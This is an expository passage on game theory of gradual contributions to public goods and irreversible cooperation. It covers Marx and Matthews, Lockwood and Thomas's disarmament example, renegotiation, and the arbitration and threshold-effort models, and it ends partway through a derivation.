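The only change is that nλ replaces λ. Over many rounds, a player comes to act as if he counted everyone's benefit from a unit, rather than only his own as in a single round. The cost X* is below this limit exactly when it is below nV, the project's worth to the group. If nλ is 1 or more, as in the running example, the payments do not shrink as we count back, and there is no limit. So if identical players are perfectly patient and have enough rounds, they can complete any project that is worth more than it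 costs, as long as completing it brings some jump.

Impatience reduces how much the group can raise. With δ = 0.2, the multiplier in the running example is only 0.4. The largest contributions are then 2, 0.8, 0.32 and so on, which total 3.33 chips per player even with endless rounds, so the group can raise no more than 10 of the 12 chips. Completing the project requires a δ above 0.25, and completing it in two rounds requires a δ of at least 0.5.

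### Approaching the goal without a last round

If there is no jump but also no last round, the players can still contribute. Each payment then relies on the ones that will follow, and there are always more to follow. For identical players who pay as fast as the constraint permits, each payment is a fixed fraction of the one before:

(1−λ)/(δ(n−1)λ)

This fraction is the reciprocal of the recursion's multiplier because it runs forwards in time. It must be below 1, or the payments would never shrink and their total would pass the completion point, after which contributions are worthless. The players can therefore make progress only if δ exceeds (1−λ)/((n−1)λ), which is 0.5 in the running example.

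With δ = 0.9, the fraction is 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent. Each player contributes about 44 per cent of his share in the first round, which is 1.78 of his 4 chips. He then contributes 0.99, 0.55 and 0.30 chips in the next three rounds. The account holds about 95 per cent of the 12 chips after five rounds and 99.7 per cent after ten.

The total never reaches 12. Whoever made the last payment would lose half of it and get nothing later in return, so they would keep the money. Players would foresee this, so the payment before it would not be worth making either, and so on back to the first. Some amount must always remain unpaid, because each payment is worthwhile only if more can follow.

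This hardly matters in practice. If the players could contribute all 12 chips at once, each would gain 2 chips over doing nothing. Under the gradual plan, that gain is worth 1.78 chips at the start, so delay loses them about a ninth of the possible benefit. A charity would be content with 99.7 per cent of its target unless the last fraction of a per cent made a special difference. In that case the benefit jumps at completion, and the players can finish the project.

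### Shorter rounds

The delay matters less if the rounds are shorter. Suppose a round lasts a year and δ is 0.9. To raise 99 per cent of the total, the players need eight payments, the last seven years after the first. If they pay monthly instead, with the same impatience per year, δ per round rises to about 0.991. Seven payments over six months are then enough, and each player's gain rises from 1.78 to about 1.98 chips. With daily rounds, they could raise the same share in a week.

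Marx and Matthews proved this more generally. If the game is long, the players value the project similarly, and they are patient or the rounds are short, there are equilibria in which they essentially complete it. In some of these, the time to completion approaches zero as the rounds become arbitrarily short, and the outcome is efficient in the limit. The players have to value the project similarly because someone who gets little from it will pay only a small amount in any round, and the others cannot threaten him with much of a loss.

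Shortening the rounds works because it shortens the time between a missed payment and the others' response. Each player pays the same total, but one who stops paying gets less of a free ride before the others find out. This suggests that for a fund drive, frequent updates would matter more than a long campaign. Matthews cautions that a δ close to 1 must stand for short rounds here. If it meant that people cared almost as much about the distant future as about today, the stream of benefits from a single unit would be so valuable that each player would pay for it himself, and there would be no free riding.

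He also shows when efficiency becomes only approximate. In the model so far, each further unit is worth nλ to the group up to the completion point and nothing beyond it. Many public goods have no such sudden drop, and each addition is worth slightly less than the one before. The best total is then the point at which one more unit is worth to the group exactly what it costs. Close to that point, the players have almost nothing left to gain from each other's future payments, but each can still save a good part of any payment he withholds, so they stop short of the best total for any δ below 1. The shortfall shrinks as the rounds get shorter, and the players come close to the best total almost at once.

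For goods of this smooth kind, Matthews found that when rounds are short, players can come close to the same outcomes whether they contribute simultaneously or in turns. Forced turns therefore lead to failures like those in Admati and Perry's game when the project yields nothing until it is complete, or when nearly all of its value arrives at the end.

But some ways of dividing the cost are impossible, even if the players are perfectly patient. In one of Matthews's examples, a total of X is worth 1 − 1/(X+1) to each of three players, and the best total for the group is about 0.73. Suppose players 1 and 2 are each to pay 0.37 and player 3 nothing. Players 1 and 2 would each gain about 0.06 compared with building nothing, but about 0.09 if they stopped at 0.41, the best total for the two of them alone. They cannot jump from below 0.41 to the goal in one round, because whoever made the final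 payment would do better to keep the money. So at some point along the way, at least one of them would gain more by stopping for good than by going on.

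## Whether the threat to stop contributing is credible

Marx and Matthews's stepwise plans depend on the threat to stop contributing for good, which deters a player only if he believes the others would carry it out.

The threat to stop contributing is credible when the project is far from completion. If nobody else contributes, a player would have to contribute everything that is missing to finish the project, and when that is more than his critical contribution, he does best to stop too. Matthews shows that if no player ever gains by adding to the total on his own, stopping forever is an equilibrium from any point in the game. A jump in benefits at completion violates that condition and makes the threat doubtful near the end.

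### When only a little is missing

The critical set consists of the totals from which at least one player would rather contribute the whole remainder than leave the project unfinished. In the 12-chip example, where the critical contribution is 2, these totals are 10 and 11 chips.

The credibility of the threat is not a problem for the plan of one chip each for four rounds. A player who holds back in round 3 leaves the account at 8, which is 4 short, and one who holds back in round 4 does so too late for anyone to respond. The problem does arise in one of the faster plans, in which each player gives 2 chips, then 1, then 1, and nothing in the last round. If someone keeps his chip in round 3, the account stands at 11 with one round left. The missing chip would cost its giver 10 cents and bring him 15, so any of the three would rather give it than see the project fail. If one of the others gives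 it, the defaulter has saved a chip and lost nothing, so everyone will want to be the player who holds back.

The others can avoid this by leaving the last chip to the defaulter. If they contribute nothing, he gains 5 cents by paying it himself. If they expect him to pay, they have no reason to contribute, because a thirteenth chip would be wasted. So he pays in round 4 the chip he owed in round 3. Nobody has to identify him, because each player knows whether the missing chip is his own.

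This works because the players have equal critical contributions. Whenever any player would be willing to finish alone, the defaulter would be too, so he does no better than under the stop-forever threat, which also left him free to finish alone. Marx and Matthews prove more generally, in their Proposition 5 and Theorem 2, that with equal critical contributions, the Nash equilibrium outcomes that satisfy their two constraints are also outcomes of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This stricter concept extends subgame perfection to games with hidden moves by specifying what players believe about the moves they did not see.

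### Players with different stakes

The defence fails if the defaulter is someone who would never finish the project. Marx and Matthews's Example 1 has two players and a project that costs 5 and is worth 4 to each player once complete. Player A gets nothing until completion and then gets 4, so his critical contribution is 4. Player B gets 0.8 from each unit as it is contributed. This adds up to 4 over the five units, so his benefit does not jump at completion and his critical contribution is zero.

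In a single round, neither player contributes. B would lose 0.2 on each unit paid, and A will not pay 5 for something worth 4. Now add a second round, and suppose that the players do not discount. If B pays 1 in the first round, 4 remains to be paid in the last. Both players know that B would lose by paying it, so A pays the 4 and breaks even, while B ends up 3 ahead.

A would like a fairer split, in which B pays 2 and he pays 3. He could threaten to give nothing if B pays less than 2, and this plan is a Nash equilibrium. But B can ignore the threat and pay 1, or slightly more to give A a definite reason to finish. Whenever the last round is known, B pays 1 and A pays 4 in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

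So players can cooperate even when a threat to stop contributing is empty. Here, because A cannot credibly refuse to finish, the project is certain to be built, and the player known to be unwilling to finish gets the whole surplus. A's inability to refuse credibly also rules out the equilibrium in which both players contribute nothing.

If there is no last round and the players lose nothing by waiting, it is again possible that neither contributes. Suppose both players expect that once B has contributed anything, he will bring the total to 4 and A will then add the last unit. A can refuse to do more because B will always have another round in which to contribute. B would spend 4 to gain 4, so he has no reason to start. Matthews uses plans of this kind to punish a player who contributes when he was supposed to give nothing.

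### What the players can see

In Marx and Matthews's Example 2, players can sustain a particular outcome if they see only the total contributed, but not if they also see who gave what, even though the extra information might be expected to help them cooperate.

The game above shows how this can happen if we add a third player, C, with the same payoffs as A. The plan has two rounds. In the first, A and C contribute 1.5 each and B contributes 1, which brings the total to 4. In the second, A and C contribute 0.5 each to finish the project. If everyone follows the plan, B ends up with 4 − 1 = 3.

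Suppose B keeps his unit, so the total is 3 rather than 4. If A sees only the total, he may think C held back. If C had held back, he would rather contribute the missing 2 units than lose a project worth 4 to him, so A leaves them to C. C makes the same mistake about A. Neither contributes, the project stops at 3 units, and B gets 2.4, less than if he had contributed his share.

When individual contributions are visible, A and C both know that B held back and will never contribute more. Either of them would rather contribute 2 units alone than lose the project, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to refuse. If they finish it, B gets 4 without contributing anything. B comes out ahead even if A and C each gamble on the other contributing. Each can secure a gain of 2 by covering the gap alone, so neither will accept a chance of completion below one half, and that is enough to leave B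 with at least 3.2 on average. The plan fails because B does better by holding back in either case.

This is a weak argument for secrecy. The plan works only because A and C suspect each other and not B, and perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows these beliefs without giving A and C any reason to hold them. Either of them would contribute the missing units himself if he suspected B. Also, even if the players could see every contribution, they could still get a unit from B by asking him to contribute first. Neither A nor C would finish the project alone with all 5 units missing, so both can credibly refuse to contribute until B has.

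### Starting again after a default

Even when no player wants to resume contributing alone, the group may want to abandon the punishment together. In the 12-chip game, suppose one player keeps his first chip, so the account holds 2 chips with three rounds left. If everyone now stops, the defaulter ends with 70 cents and the others with 60. If they contribute the other 10 chips instead, all three can end with 90. They would all gain by agreeing to start again, and if they always do, the threat to stop forever deters nobody.

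Economists have studied this problem mostly in repeated games, in which the same players face the same choices in every round. They call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the players would never all want to replace what it prescribes. Joseph Farrell conjectured that in the repeated prisoners' dilemma this requirement would leave only the outcome of the one-shot game, with no cooperation. Eric van Damme, in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), showed that the conjecture is badly wrong when players are patient. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, reported a more general theorem on sustaining cooperation when renegotiation rules out punishments that harm both players.

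A threat can be credible if the punishment hurts the defaulter but not those who impose it. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, the player who cheated can be required to cooperate for a while as the other defects, before both return to cooperating. The innocent player gains from this, so he has no reason to end it early. The cheat accepts the punishment because cooperation resumes only if he does.

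The 12-chip game allows something similar. Suppose the defaulter has to give 2 chips in the second round, while the others give 1, and all three then give 1 in each of the last two rounds. Everyone has then given 4 chips and earns 90 cents, as originally planned, so the two who gave on time lose nothing by insisting on these terms. The danger is a restart on easier terms for the defaulter. If all three shared the remaining 10 chips equally, he would give two-thirds of a chip less than planned, and everyone would have a reason to default first.

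The theorems don't apply directly to joint projects. Evans and Maskin (1989) found that almost every two-person game, repeated infinitely often by sufficiently patient players, has an efficient equilibrium that passes the weaker of two tests for renegotiation. But a joint project usually has more than two contributors, and it changes as it grows. Near completion, there may be too little left to contribute for repayment to be a serious penalty, and a deadline may leave no time for repayment.

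The objection also depends on the players still believing each other's promises after a default. *Reneging and Renegotiation* models players who are likely to distrust anyone who has cheated before. In some games this distrust allows much more cooperation than the standard theory of renegotiation does, presumably because cheats find it harder to persuade the others not to punish them. In other games it rules out efficient equilibria, even for very patient players.

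### Goals instead of a permanent stop

A milder arrangement avoids a permanent breakdown. In what Matthews calls a contribution goal equilibrium, the plan is a series of goals for the total contributed, each assigned to one player. The player responsible for the next goal gives nothing until the current one is reached. A default therefore delays the next goal, and the plan resumes once the defaulter makes up the shortfall. Players' contributions depend only on the total so far, not on who defaulted, so this is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

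A delay can deter a player in the same cases as a permanent stop. Suppose that going on with the plan, after deducting all his remaining instalments, is worth 3 chips more to him than a permanent stop. If he skips a round and nobody ever contributes again, he loses all 3. If the same plan resumes a round later, with δ = 0.9, it is worth 2.7 to him, so he loses 0.3. He prefers to pay in both cases, and would do so as long as going on is worth more to him than a permanent stop. But the margin is much thinner with goals, where skipping only causes a delay. If the rounds are short and δ = 0.99, he would lose only 0.03 chips by skipping, and a little carelessness or spite could outweigh that. The advantage of goals is that a mistake only delays the project by a round instead of ending it.

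Goals also work only if each player is willing to wait for his partner to meet them, and an impatient player may not be. Compte and Jehiel's unequal partners take turns contributing to a 12-unit project worth 9 to one and 11 to the other. Suppose the first is to bring the total to 4, after which the keener player is to contribute the remaining 8. If the first player stops at 3.5, the keener one can contribute 8.5 immediately and gain 2.5. He could instead wait for the missing half unit and contribute 8 two rounds from now, but with δ = 0.9 that is worth only 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so he contributes immediately. By Matthews's formula, he would cover any shortfall up to 0.57, so the first player has no reason to reach his goal.

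Without discounting, the keener player would wait, and the two could sustain any division of the cost that asked neither for more than the project is worth to him. They could also give nothing. Once δ is below 1 but close to it, only Compte and Jehiel's equilibrium remains, with payments of 1 and 11. In this game, a small change in patience eliminates almost every equilibrium. Matthews finds no such discontinuity when the benefit grows smoothly with the total and nobody gains by contributing on his own. In that case, slightly impatient players can at least come close to the goals they could reach without discounting.

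### Why giving nothing remains possible

Most of these replies defend cooperation by showing that the players could believe certain threats, but the same threats can support much worse outcomes. Suppose two donors each value a project at 10. It costs 12 and yields nothing until it is finished. One donor might consider giving 3, hoping the other will give the remaining 9. But the other can wait for him to finish the project alone, because once he has spent the 3, he would rather pay 9 more than lose a benefit of 10. He would then have paid 12 in all and lost 2, so he does better not to start. If both donors expect this, neither gives anything, and subgame perfection does not rule this outcome out.

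Tests for renegotiation may not help either. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* points out that repeating a one-shot equilibrium forever passes the weaker test, which compares only parts of a single agreement. An agreement to give nothing has no better part to switch to. The stronger test compares it with other agreements and can reject it, but this assumes that the players can find a better agreement and move to it together, which is what is in doubt.

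The theory therefore shows that cooperation is possible but is little help in predicting whether it will happen. It does limit which outcomes players can reach. The folk theorem holds that in many repeated games, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than he could be on his own. Matthews shows that contribution games have no such theorem, because the threat to withhold payments weakens as fewer payments remain. An efficient outcome can be even approximately achieved only if it lies in the "core", meaning that no group of players could do better by leaving the others out and paying for its own project.

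In one of his examples, a total of X is worth 2√X to each of three players. The best total is 9, which is worth 6 to each player. A pair acting alone would choose 4 and have a joint net gain of 4, so under the plan no pair can contribute more than 8 of the 9 units, and each player must contribute at least 1. A player acting alone could gain 1, so no player can contribute more than 5. The theory does not determine the division within those bounds.

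Tajika proposes a rule that removes the bad equilibria for threshold goods. Each player may contribute as much as he likes, in any round, but only once. After a donor gives 3, his partner can't leave him to finish the project, because he isn't allowed to pay again. If the partner doesn't supply the other 9, nobody will, so the partner pays and the first donor gains 7. Giving nothing is no longer an equilibrium. Delay isn't one either, because a donor who expects to pay later would rather pay slightly less now and leave the others to make up the difference. Every equilibrium therefore completes the project in the first round, however impatient the players are.

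The result requires a deadline, at least as many rounds as players, and some loss to contributors if the project fails. In Tajika's version, players commit to their gifts when they choose them but pay on completion or at the deadline. With too few rounds, players may still give nothing. This can happen if a project costs 12, three donors value it at 5 each, and there are only two rounds, because a donor who moves first cannot rely on the other two to coordinate in the last round.

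Tajika cites a field experiment by Kamdar and colleagues (2015), in which a charity promised donors that if they made one gift, it would never ask again. Initial donations doubled in size. This fits the theory, though some donors may have paid just to stop the letters. A charity would also find it hard to turn down a second gift, so Tajika suggests using an agency that runs many campaigns and would lose its reputation by accepting one. For goods without a threshold, earlier studies that he reviews found that limiting donors to one gift reduces total contributions, because the first donor gives little and leaves the rest to later donors.

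## Why cooperation that cannot be undone has to grow gradually

The players in these games cannot take back what they have paid, so they can punish a defaulter only by refusing to pay more. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study players who each choose a level of cooperation that they can raise but never lower, a condition called irreversibility. Cooperation then rises over many rounds, a pattern called gradualism, because an immediate move to the full level would not be an equilibrium. They think Schelling may have been the first to make this point.

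Disarmament is one of their examples. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each. Each missile a country gives up lowers its own payoff by 0.4 in every round from then on and raises its rival's by 0.6. (This corresponds to a contribution game with λ = 0.6, in which each unit contributed takes 1 from the giver and returns 0.6 to each player.) If both countries give up all their missiles, each gains 60 − 40 = 20 a round.

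Suppose first that the countries only store the missiles and can take them out again at any time. If one country cheats on an agreement to store all 100, it gains 60 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the other country takes its own missiles back. If it keeps the agreement, it gains 20 in every round, which is worth 200 when δ is 0.9. So neither country cheats, and they can store everything in the first round. This works whenever δ is at least two-thirds.

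Now suppose that the countries destroy the missiles and cannot rebuild them. A country that keeps its missiles while its rival destroys all 100 gains 60 in every round from then on. With δ = 0.9, that is worth 600, compared with 200 for keeping the agreement. More patience does not help, because it increases both values in the same proportion. In Lockwood and Thomas's terms, the countries have lost their "sticks" and have only "carrots", which are the further increases in cooperation that each can withhold. They must therefore always have some increase left to withhold.

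### The condition for a rising plan

In the general model, both players choose their levels of cooperation at the same time in each round, and there is no last round. A player's payoff in a round is π(own level, other's level). It decreases with his own level and increases with the other's, so neither player gains by raising his level alone. The efficient level, c*, gives both players the highest payoff they can get by choosing the same level.

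Suppose both players are to follow the same rising plan, with levels c(1), c(2), c(3) and so on. The plan is an equilibrium exactly when, for every round t,

π(c(t−1), c(t)) / (1−δ) ≤ π(c(t), c(t)) + δπ(c(t+1), c(t+1)) + δ²π(c(t+2), c(t+2)) + …

The left side is what a player gets if he skips the step in round t. He stays at his old level while his partner moves to the new one. Neither ever moves again, so he receives the same payoff forever, and dividing it by 1−δ gives the value of that stream. The right side is what he gets by following the plan.

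The threat behind this condition is credible at every point in the game, because neither player would ever want to resume alone.

The condition also shows why the players never reach full cooperation. As in Marx and Matthews's game without a jump, neither player would take a last step, because his partner would have no further increases to withhold. If the players cooperate at all, their levels must therefore keep rising forever without reaching their limit. The players also cannot pass through c* on the way to a higher level. No later payoff would be better than the payoff at c*, and a player who stayed below c* while his partner moved up would get more than that payoff in every round.

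Under the best plan, the condition holds with equality in every round. If a player strictly preferred to take some step, that step could be slightly larger, which would make the steps before and after it easier to sustain.

### When each further step is worth the same

In the missile example, each further missile costs its owner 0.4 and benefits the rival by 0.6, right up to the last one. Lockwood and Thomas call this the linear kinked case, because the payoffs rise in a straight line to a ceiling. Each step on the best plan is then a fixed fraction of the one before:

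(1−λ)/(δλ)

This fraction is the two-player version of the one Marx and Matthews found for projects with no jump at completion. With λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, the fraction is 0.74, and the first step is the remaining 26 per cent of the efficient level.

| Round | Missiles each destroys | Total destroyed by each | Payoff in this round | Payoff in this and every later round if a country skips this step |
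|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 45.1 | 9.0 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 69.9 | 14.0 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 77.7 | 15.5 | 18.7 |

After five steps each country has destroyed about 78 per cent of its missiles, and after ten about 95 per cent. A country that skips the first step gets 15.6 a round forever, three times what it would get in that round by complying. But the payoff from complying keeps rising towards 20, and with δ = 0.9 the two streams are worth exactly the same. The plan is therefore worth as much as a steady 15.6 a round, compared with 20 if the countries could disarm at once.

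The critical value of δ is (1−λ)/λ, or 0.67 here, the same as when the missiles were only in storage. If δ is below this value, each step would have to be larger than the last, and Lockwood and Thomas show that no equilibrium involves any cooperation. If δ is even slightly above it, cooperation approaches the efficient level.

The payoffs change smoothly despite this leap from nothing to nearly everything. With δ = 0.7, the countries still approach complete disarmament, but the first step is fewer than five missiles and the plan is worth only 2.9 a round. Greater patience speeds up disarmament, but even as δ approaches 1, the first step never exceeds a third of the missiles.

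Marx and Matthews had already constructed this plan and shown that it is nearly efficient when players are very patient. Lockwood and Thomas add that, for two players, it is the best available plan at any δ above the critical value. An unequal plan cannot improve the joint payoff. There are also worse equilibria. If the countries start with 13 missiles instead of 26 and shrink their steps at the same rate, they end up at about half the efficient level. If they start with none, they stay at zero.

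Taking turns does little harm in this case. If the countries follow the same sequence of levels but move alternately, the second mover still gets the equivalent of 15.6 a round, and the first mover gets about 14. The loss disappears as δ approaches 1. Unlike Admati and Perry's project, this one brings a benefit at every step.

### When the last steps are worth less

A country might lose little security by giving up its first missiles and much more by giving up its last. Suppose that disarming to level c, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduces a country's payoff by c²/2 a round and raises its rival's by c. Full disarmament is still the best outcome for the pair, giving each country a payoff of 0.5 a round. But with a discount factor of δ = 0.8, disarmament in the best equilibrium approaches only 0.8. The countries start at 0.4, then move to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, and reach about 0.69 by the tenth round.

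The countries stop short of the efficient level because a further step would eventually lose them more than they could expect in return. At level c, a country that gives up a little more loses c per unit and can expect a similar step from its rival a round later, which is worth δ per unit today. The exchange is worthwhile only while c is below δ. At a level of 0.9, a country with δ = 0.8 would lose 0.9 per unit in return for something worth 0.8, so it would need the rival's next step to be larger than its own. The rival would need the same in return, and the steps would keep growing until they passed the efficient level.

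In general, cooperation converges to the point where the cost of a small joint increase, divided by its benefit, equals δ. At the efficient level that ratio is 1, because the last unit is worth exactly what it costs. If payoffs are smooth there, with no kink or jump, the limit is below the efficient level for any δ below 1. In the linear case the ratio stays at 0.67 up to the ceiling, so a single critical value of δ determines whether players eventually cooperate fully or not at all.

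This shortfall may not matter much in practice. In the example, the best plan is worth 0.4 a round when δ is 0.8 and 0.45 when δ is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for immediate disarmament. Lockwood and Thomas prove that in both the linear and the smooth case the shortfall shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

In the working-paper version of *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (1999) apply the smooth case to two firms in a declining industry. Demand has fallen for good, and both firms would earn more if each scrapped some plant, but each would rather the other did it. Scrapping is irreversible because nobody makes the specialised machines any more. The firms' managers produce as much as capacity allows, so the owners can restrict output only by scrapping.

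Suppose each firm has a capacity of 100, and their joint profits would be highest if each had 90. By Lockwood and Thomas's formula, firms with δ = 0.9 can only reduce capacity gradually towards 92.3. If demand had fallen less, so that the best capacity was 98, they would scrap nothing. Here "efficient" refers only to the two firms' profits. Their customers benefit from the excess capacity because it leads to more output and lower prices.

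Irreversibility does much more damage when a player's last step produces a jump in benefit that goes only to the partner. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a player's benefit comes entirely from his partner's cooperation and doubles from 1 to 2 when the partner reaches the full level. His own cooperation reduces his payoff by at most 0.5. Full cooperation would give each player 1.5 a round, but however patient they are, they never get more than 0.5 because neither takes the last step.

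In Marx and Matthews's model, the jump in benefits at completion encourages contributions because the player who makes the last payment also receives it. By contrast, a country that felt safe only once its rival's last missile was gone would still have no reason to destroy its own last missile.

### Being able to undo a little

Most commitments can be partly undone, which puts them between storing missiles and destroying them for good. Lockwood and Thomas's working paper covers these cases by letting a player reduce his level of cooperation by a fixed percentage each round. This makes default more tempting, because a defaulter can undo some of his earlier cooperation as well as skip the next step. It also makes punishment harsher, because his partner can do the same.

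In the linear case, the harsher punishment always outweighs the extra gain from defaulting, provided that δ is above the critical value. In the missile example, each missile a defaulter rebuilds raises its payoff by 0.4 a round. Each missile its rival rebuilds in reply lowers the defaulter's payoff by 0.6 a round, starting one round later, which discounts to 0.54 when δ is 0.9. The rival also has more missiles to rebuild, because it has just carried out the step that the defaulter skipped.

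The ability to rebuild can make a much larger first step possible. With δ = 0.9, if each country can rebuild 15 per cent of its destroyed missiles per round, the largest possible first step rises from 26 missiles to 76, and the second step can complete the disarmament. If they can rebuild a little over 22 per cent, they can destroy all their missiles at once. Very patient countries, with δ of at least 0.995, can do this even if they can rebuild only 1 per cent per round.

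Lockwood and Thomas prove that when payoffs are linear and δ is above its critical value, any degree of reversibility lets the players reach full cooperation in a finite number of rounds. Below that value, the players do not cooperate even with some reversibility.

For smooth payoffs, the proof shows only that a small amount of reversibility raises both the level that cooperation approaches and the players' payoffs. Near that level, the temptation to deviate and the punishment for deviating almost cancel out, so the proof relies on finer differences between them and does not extend to large reversals. When δ is fixed, cooperation still grows gradually even with a small amount of reversibility.

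The model would imply that negotiators who make every concession permanent give up their best means of enforcement. I would not take this conclusion that far, because the model's players always see each other's levels correctly and never retaliate by mistake. Two governments that can rearm quickly may do so because of a false report, and destroying weapons permanently protects them from that.

Some real measures are much harder to undo than others. Complex weapons are hard to rebuild, and converting cars back from unleaded fuel, another of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, would be expensive. A company can restart a paused AI training run much more easily. Lockwood and Thomas expect gradualism wherever a reversal is possible but very costly.

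Cooperation can also grow gradually when it is reversible. Governments have cut tariffs over successive rounds of trade talks, although they can raise them again whenever they like. In their working paper, Lockwood and Thomas suggested that irreversible investment might explain these gradual cuts. In the published version, they prefer other economists' explanations, in which the first tariff cuts change the economy. In one of these, workers leave a protected industry and lose the skills that made them productive there. Their country then has less to gain by going back on the deal, so it can credibly promise a further cut.

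### Without discounting, or with a way out

Gale (2001) also studies irreversible cooperation in *Monotone games with positive spillovers*, where any number of players repeat a game forever and can raise their actions but never lower them. "Positive spillovers" means that each player's action benefits the others. Lockwood and Thomas report that Gale's results apply to a turn-taking version of their own model. If nobody discounts the future, the players can reach the efficient outcome in the long run. If there are only two players, they can also reach any other efficient outcome that leaves neither worse off than he could be on his own.

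This agrees with the rule for smooth payoffs, under which the shortfall disappears as δ approaches 1. But players who do not discount lose nothing by waiting, so the result does not show how long cooperation would take or how much the delay would reduce the payoffs of players who do discount. Gale also allows a player to gain from his own last step, as he would if payoffs jumped when the project was completed. Lockwood and Thomas rule this out, which lets them describe the best path exactly for impatient players.

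Matthews (2008), in *Achievable Outcomes in Smooth Dynamic Contribution Games*, keeps the discounting and allows more than two players. He finds that players can reach a given set of contributions only if no group of them would do better by themselves with smaller contributions, which is a weaker test than the core. This test suits a game in which a group can break off a rising plan early but cannot reverse it. If free riding is so tempting that giving nothing is always best in a single round, the players can come close to any set of contributions that passes the test, as long as the rounds are short enough.

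In all these games, the worst a player can do is stop contributing. In their 2004 paper on gradualism in bargaining and contribution games, Compte and Jehiel also let players leave. They assume that each concession increases what the other side would get if the talks ended at that point, and that ending the talks this way is less efficient than reaching an agreement. They show that these two conditions are enough to force the parties to concede gradually.

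An earlier paper, *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations* (Compte and Jehiel, 1995), shows the mechanism most clearly. Two parties dividing a pie take turns, and each can either concede part of what is still in dispute or call an arbitrator, who splits the disputed part equally. Arbitration costs each party a fixed amount. In equilibrium, no concession is larger than four times that amount.

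Suppose two parties are dividing a pie worth 100. Either can call an arbitrator, who splits whatever has not been conceded equally, and arbitration costs each side 5. A party that calls the arbitrator immediately gets 50 − 5 = 45. If it concedes 30 instead, its opponent can call the arbitrator and get 30 + 35 − 5 = 60. The opponent will therefore not settle for less than 60, which leaves the first party at most 40, less than it would have got from immediate arbitration. If the first party concedes 20, the opponent can get 20 + 40 − 5 = 55. That leaves 45, the same as immediate arbitration, so 20 is the most the first party can concede without ending up worse off.

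Contributions to a joint project also have to grow gradually if a contributor can stop the campaign and build something smaller with the money raised so far. A large early gift makes stopping more attractive to the partner, so the giver holds back. In Lockwood and Thomas's game, the danger is instead that the partner will do nothing after a large step.

This changes what determines the size of the steps. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, players can take larger steps if they are more patient or if they can undo some of their cooperation. In Compte and Jehiel's model, the largest possible concession depends on the cost of a breakdown. If arbitration cost each side 10 instead of 5, that limit would double to 40, and if arbitration were free, neither side would concede anything.

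The arbitration game also has only one solution, which the parties can find by repeatedly ruling out moves that could never serve them well. They do not need to agree on a plan or expect the same punishment, and they cannot get stuck in an equilibrium without cooperation, as Lockwood and Thomas's players can. Progress can still be slow, because small concessions take time to add up and the parties may fight a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give way first.

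## Steady effort towards a threshold

In most of the models so far, players contribute because the others would stop if they did not. In another group of models, nobody punishes anyone. The players work on a project continuously, and each bases their effort only on how far the project has come, as in a Markov perfect equilibrium. Unlike players with contribution goals, they never wait for someone to catch up. Assuming that effort depends only on progress is reasonable for a large team whose members cannot easily check on each other. A player's work today still influences the others, because it changes the total they will see tomorrow. Whether they respond by working more or less depends on when the project yields its benefits.

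### When progress lets the others relax

In *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, Fershtman and Nitzan (1991) studied a good that provides benefits continuously and has no completion point, such as a park its neighbours keep improving. The benefit at each moment depends on the total contributed so far, and each further unit of effort is harder to provide than the one before. They found that free riding gets worse when the players can see the total and adjust to it.

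An example with two players and two rounds shows why. Suppose that when the total is X, one more unit is worth 65 − X to each player, and that supplying a units in one round costs a²/2, so the next unit costs about a. If each player had to fix his contributions for both rounds in advance, he would supply 13 units per round. The total would be 52, and another unit would then be worth 13 to each player and cost him 13.

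If the players can instead see the total after the first round, each supplies 10 units in that round and 15 in the second, for a total of only 50. A unit is now worth 15 to each player, but a player who adds one in the first round knows that his partner will supply a third of a unit less in the second. The extra unit is therefore worth only 10 to him, so he stops at 10 units. The best total for the pair would be about 58. As Fershtman and Nitzan put it, a player can free ride on future contributions as well as on current ones. Economists call such contributions strategic substitutes, because the more one player does, the less the others want to do.

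This result depends on which equilibrium the players are in. Fershtman and Nitzan studied strategies in which effort changes linearly with the total. Wirl (1996), in a reply also called *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, studied nonlinear strategies in the same game. *Private Investment of a Public Project*, by Dockner and Nishimura, reports that he found some that leave every player better off.

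Dockner and Nishimura go further with a model of their own, in which the good slowly wears out and no unit is worth its cost to the player who supplies it. Players give nothing if they cannot see the total, but if they can, there is an equilibrium in which everyone gives more as the total grows, by just enough to make an extra unit worth its cost to whoever supplies it. The players can even keep the total at the best level for the group. I would not rely on this, because every player is indifferent about how much he gives and, by the paper's equation, any small departure from the best level grows from round to round.

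### When progress encourages the others

If the players receive nothing until the project is complete, progress has the opposite effect. Kessing (2007), in *Strategic Complementarity in the Dynamic Private Provision of a Discrete Public Good*, showed that contributions are then strategic complements, so one player's work makes the others want to do more.

Yildirim (2006), in *Getting the Ball Rolling*, found the same pattern among players who do not know each other's costs. The project in his model needs a certain number of steps, and it advances by one step in every round in which at least one player contributes. Each player's cost of contributing changes from round to round, so he waits for a round when it is low and hopes that someone else will contribute first.

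Suppose there are two players, the finished project is worth 1 to each, δ is 0.9, and every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With three steps left, each player has about a 15 per cent chance of contributing. The chance rises to about 18 per cent with two steps left and 21 per cent with one. A step is worth more to a player when the reward is closer, so he accepts higher costs.

In their lecture notes, Georgiadis and Powell solve a version with continuous effort and no secrets. Each of n players chooses his effort a at every moment, at a cost of a²/2 per year. When the players' accumulated effort reaches the completion point Q, each receives V. The players discount at a rate r. A rate of 0.1 per year corresponds to a δ of about 0.9 for a year-long round.

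Let Π be what the game is worth to a player when the total is q, and let Π′ be what one more unit of progress is worth to him. A little more effort costs him a per unit, so he works up to the point where a = Π′. While he waits, he also needs a return of r on the value Π. That return comes from the progress that all n players make, less the cost of his own effort:

rΠ = n × a × Π′ − a²/2 = (2n−1)/2 × a²

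At completion Π equals V, which gives the effort in the last moments:
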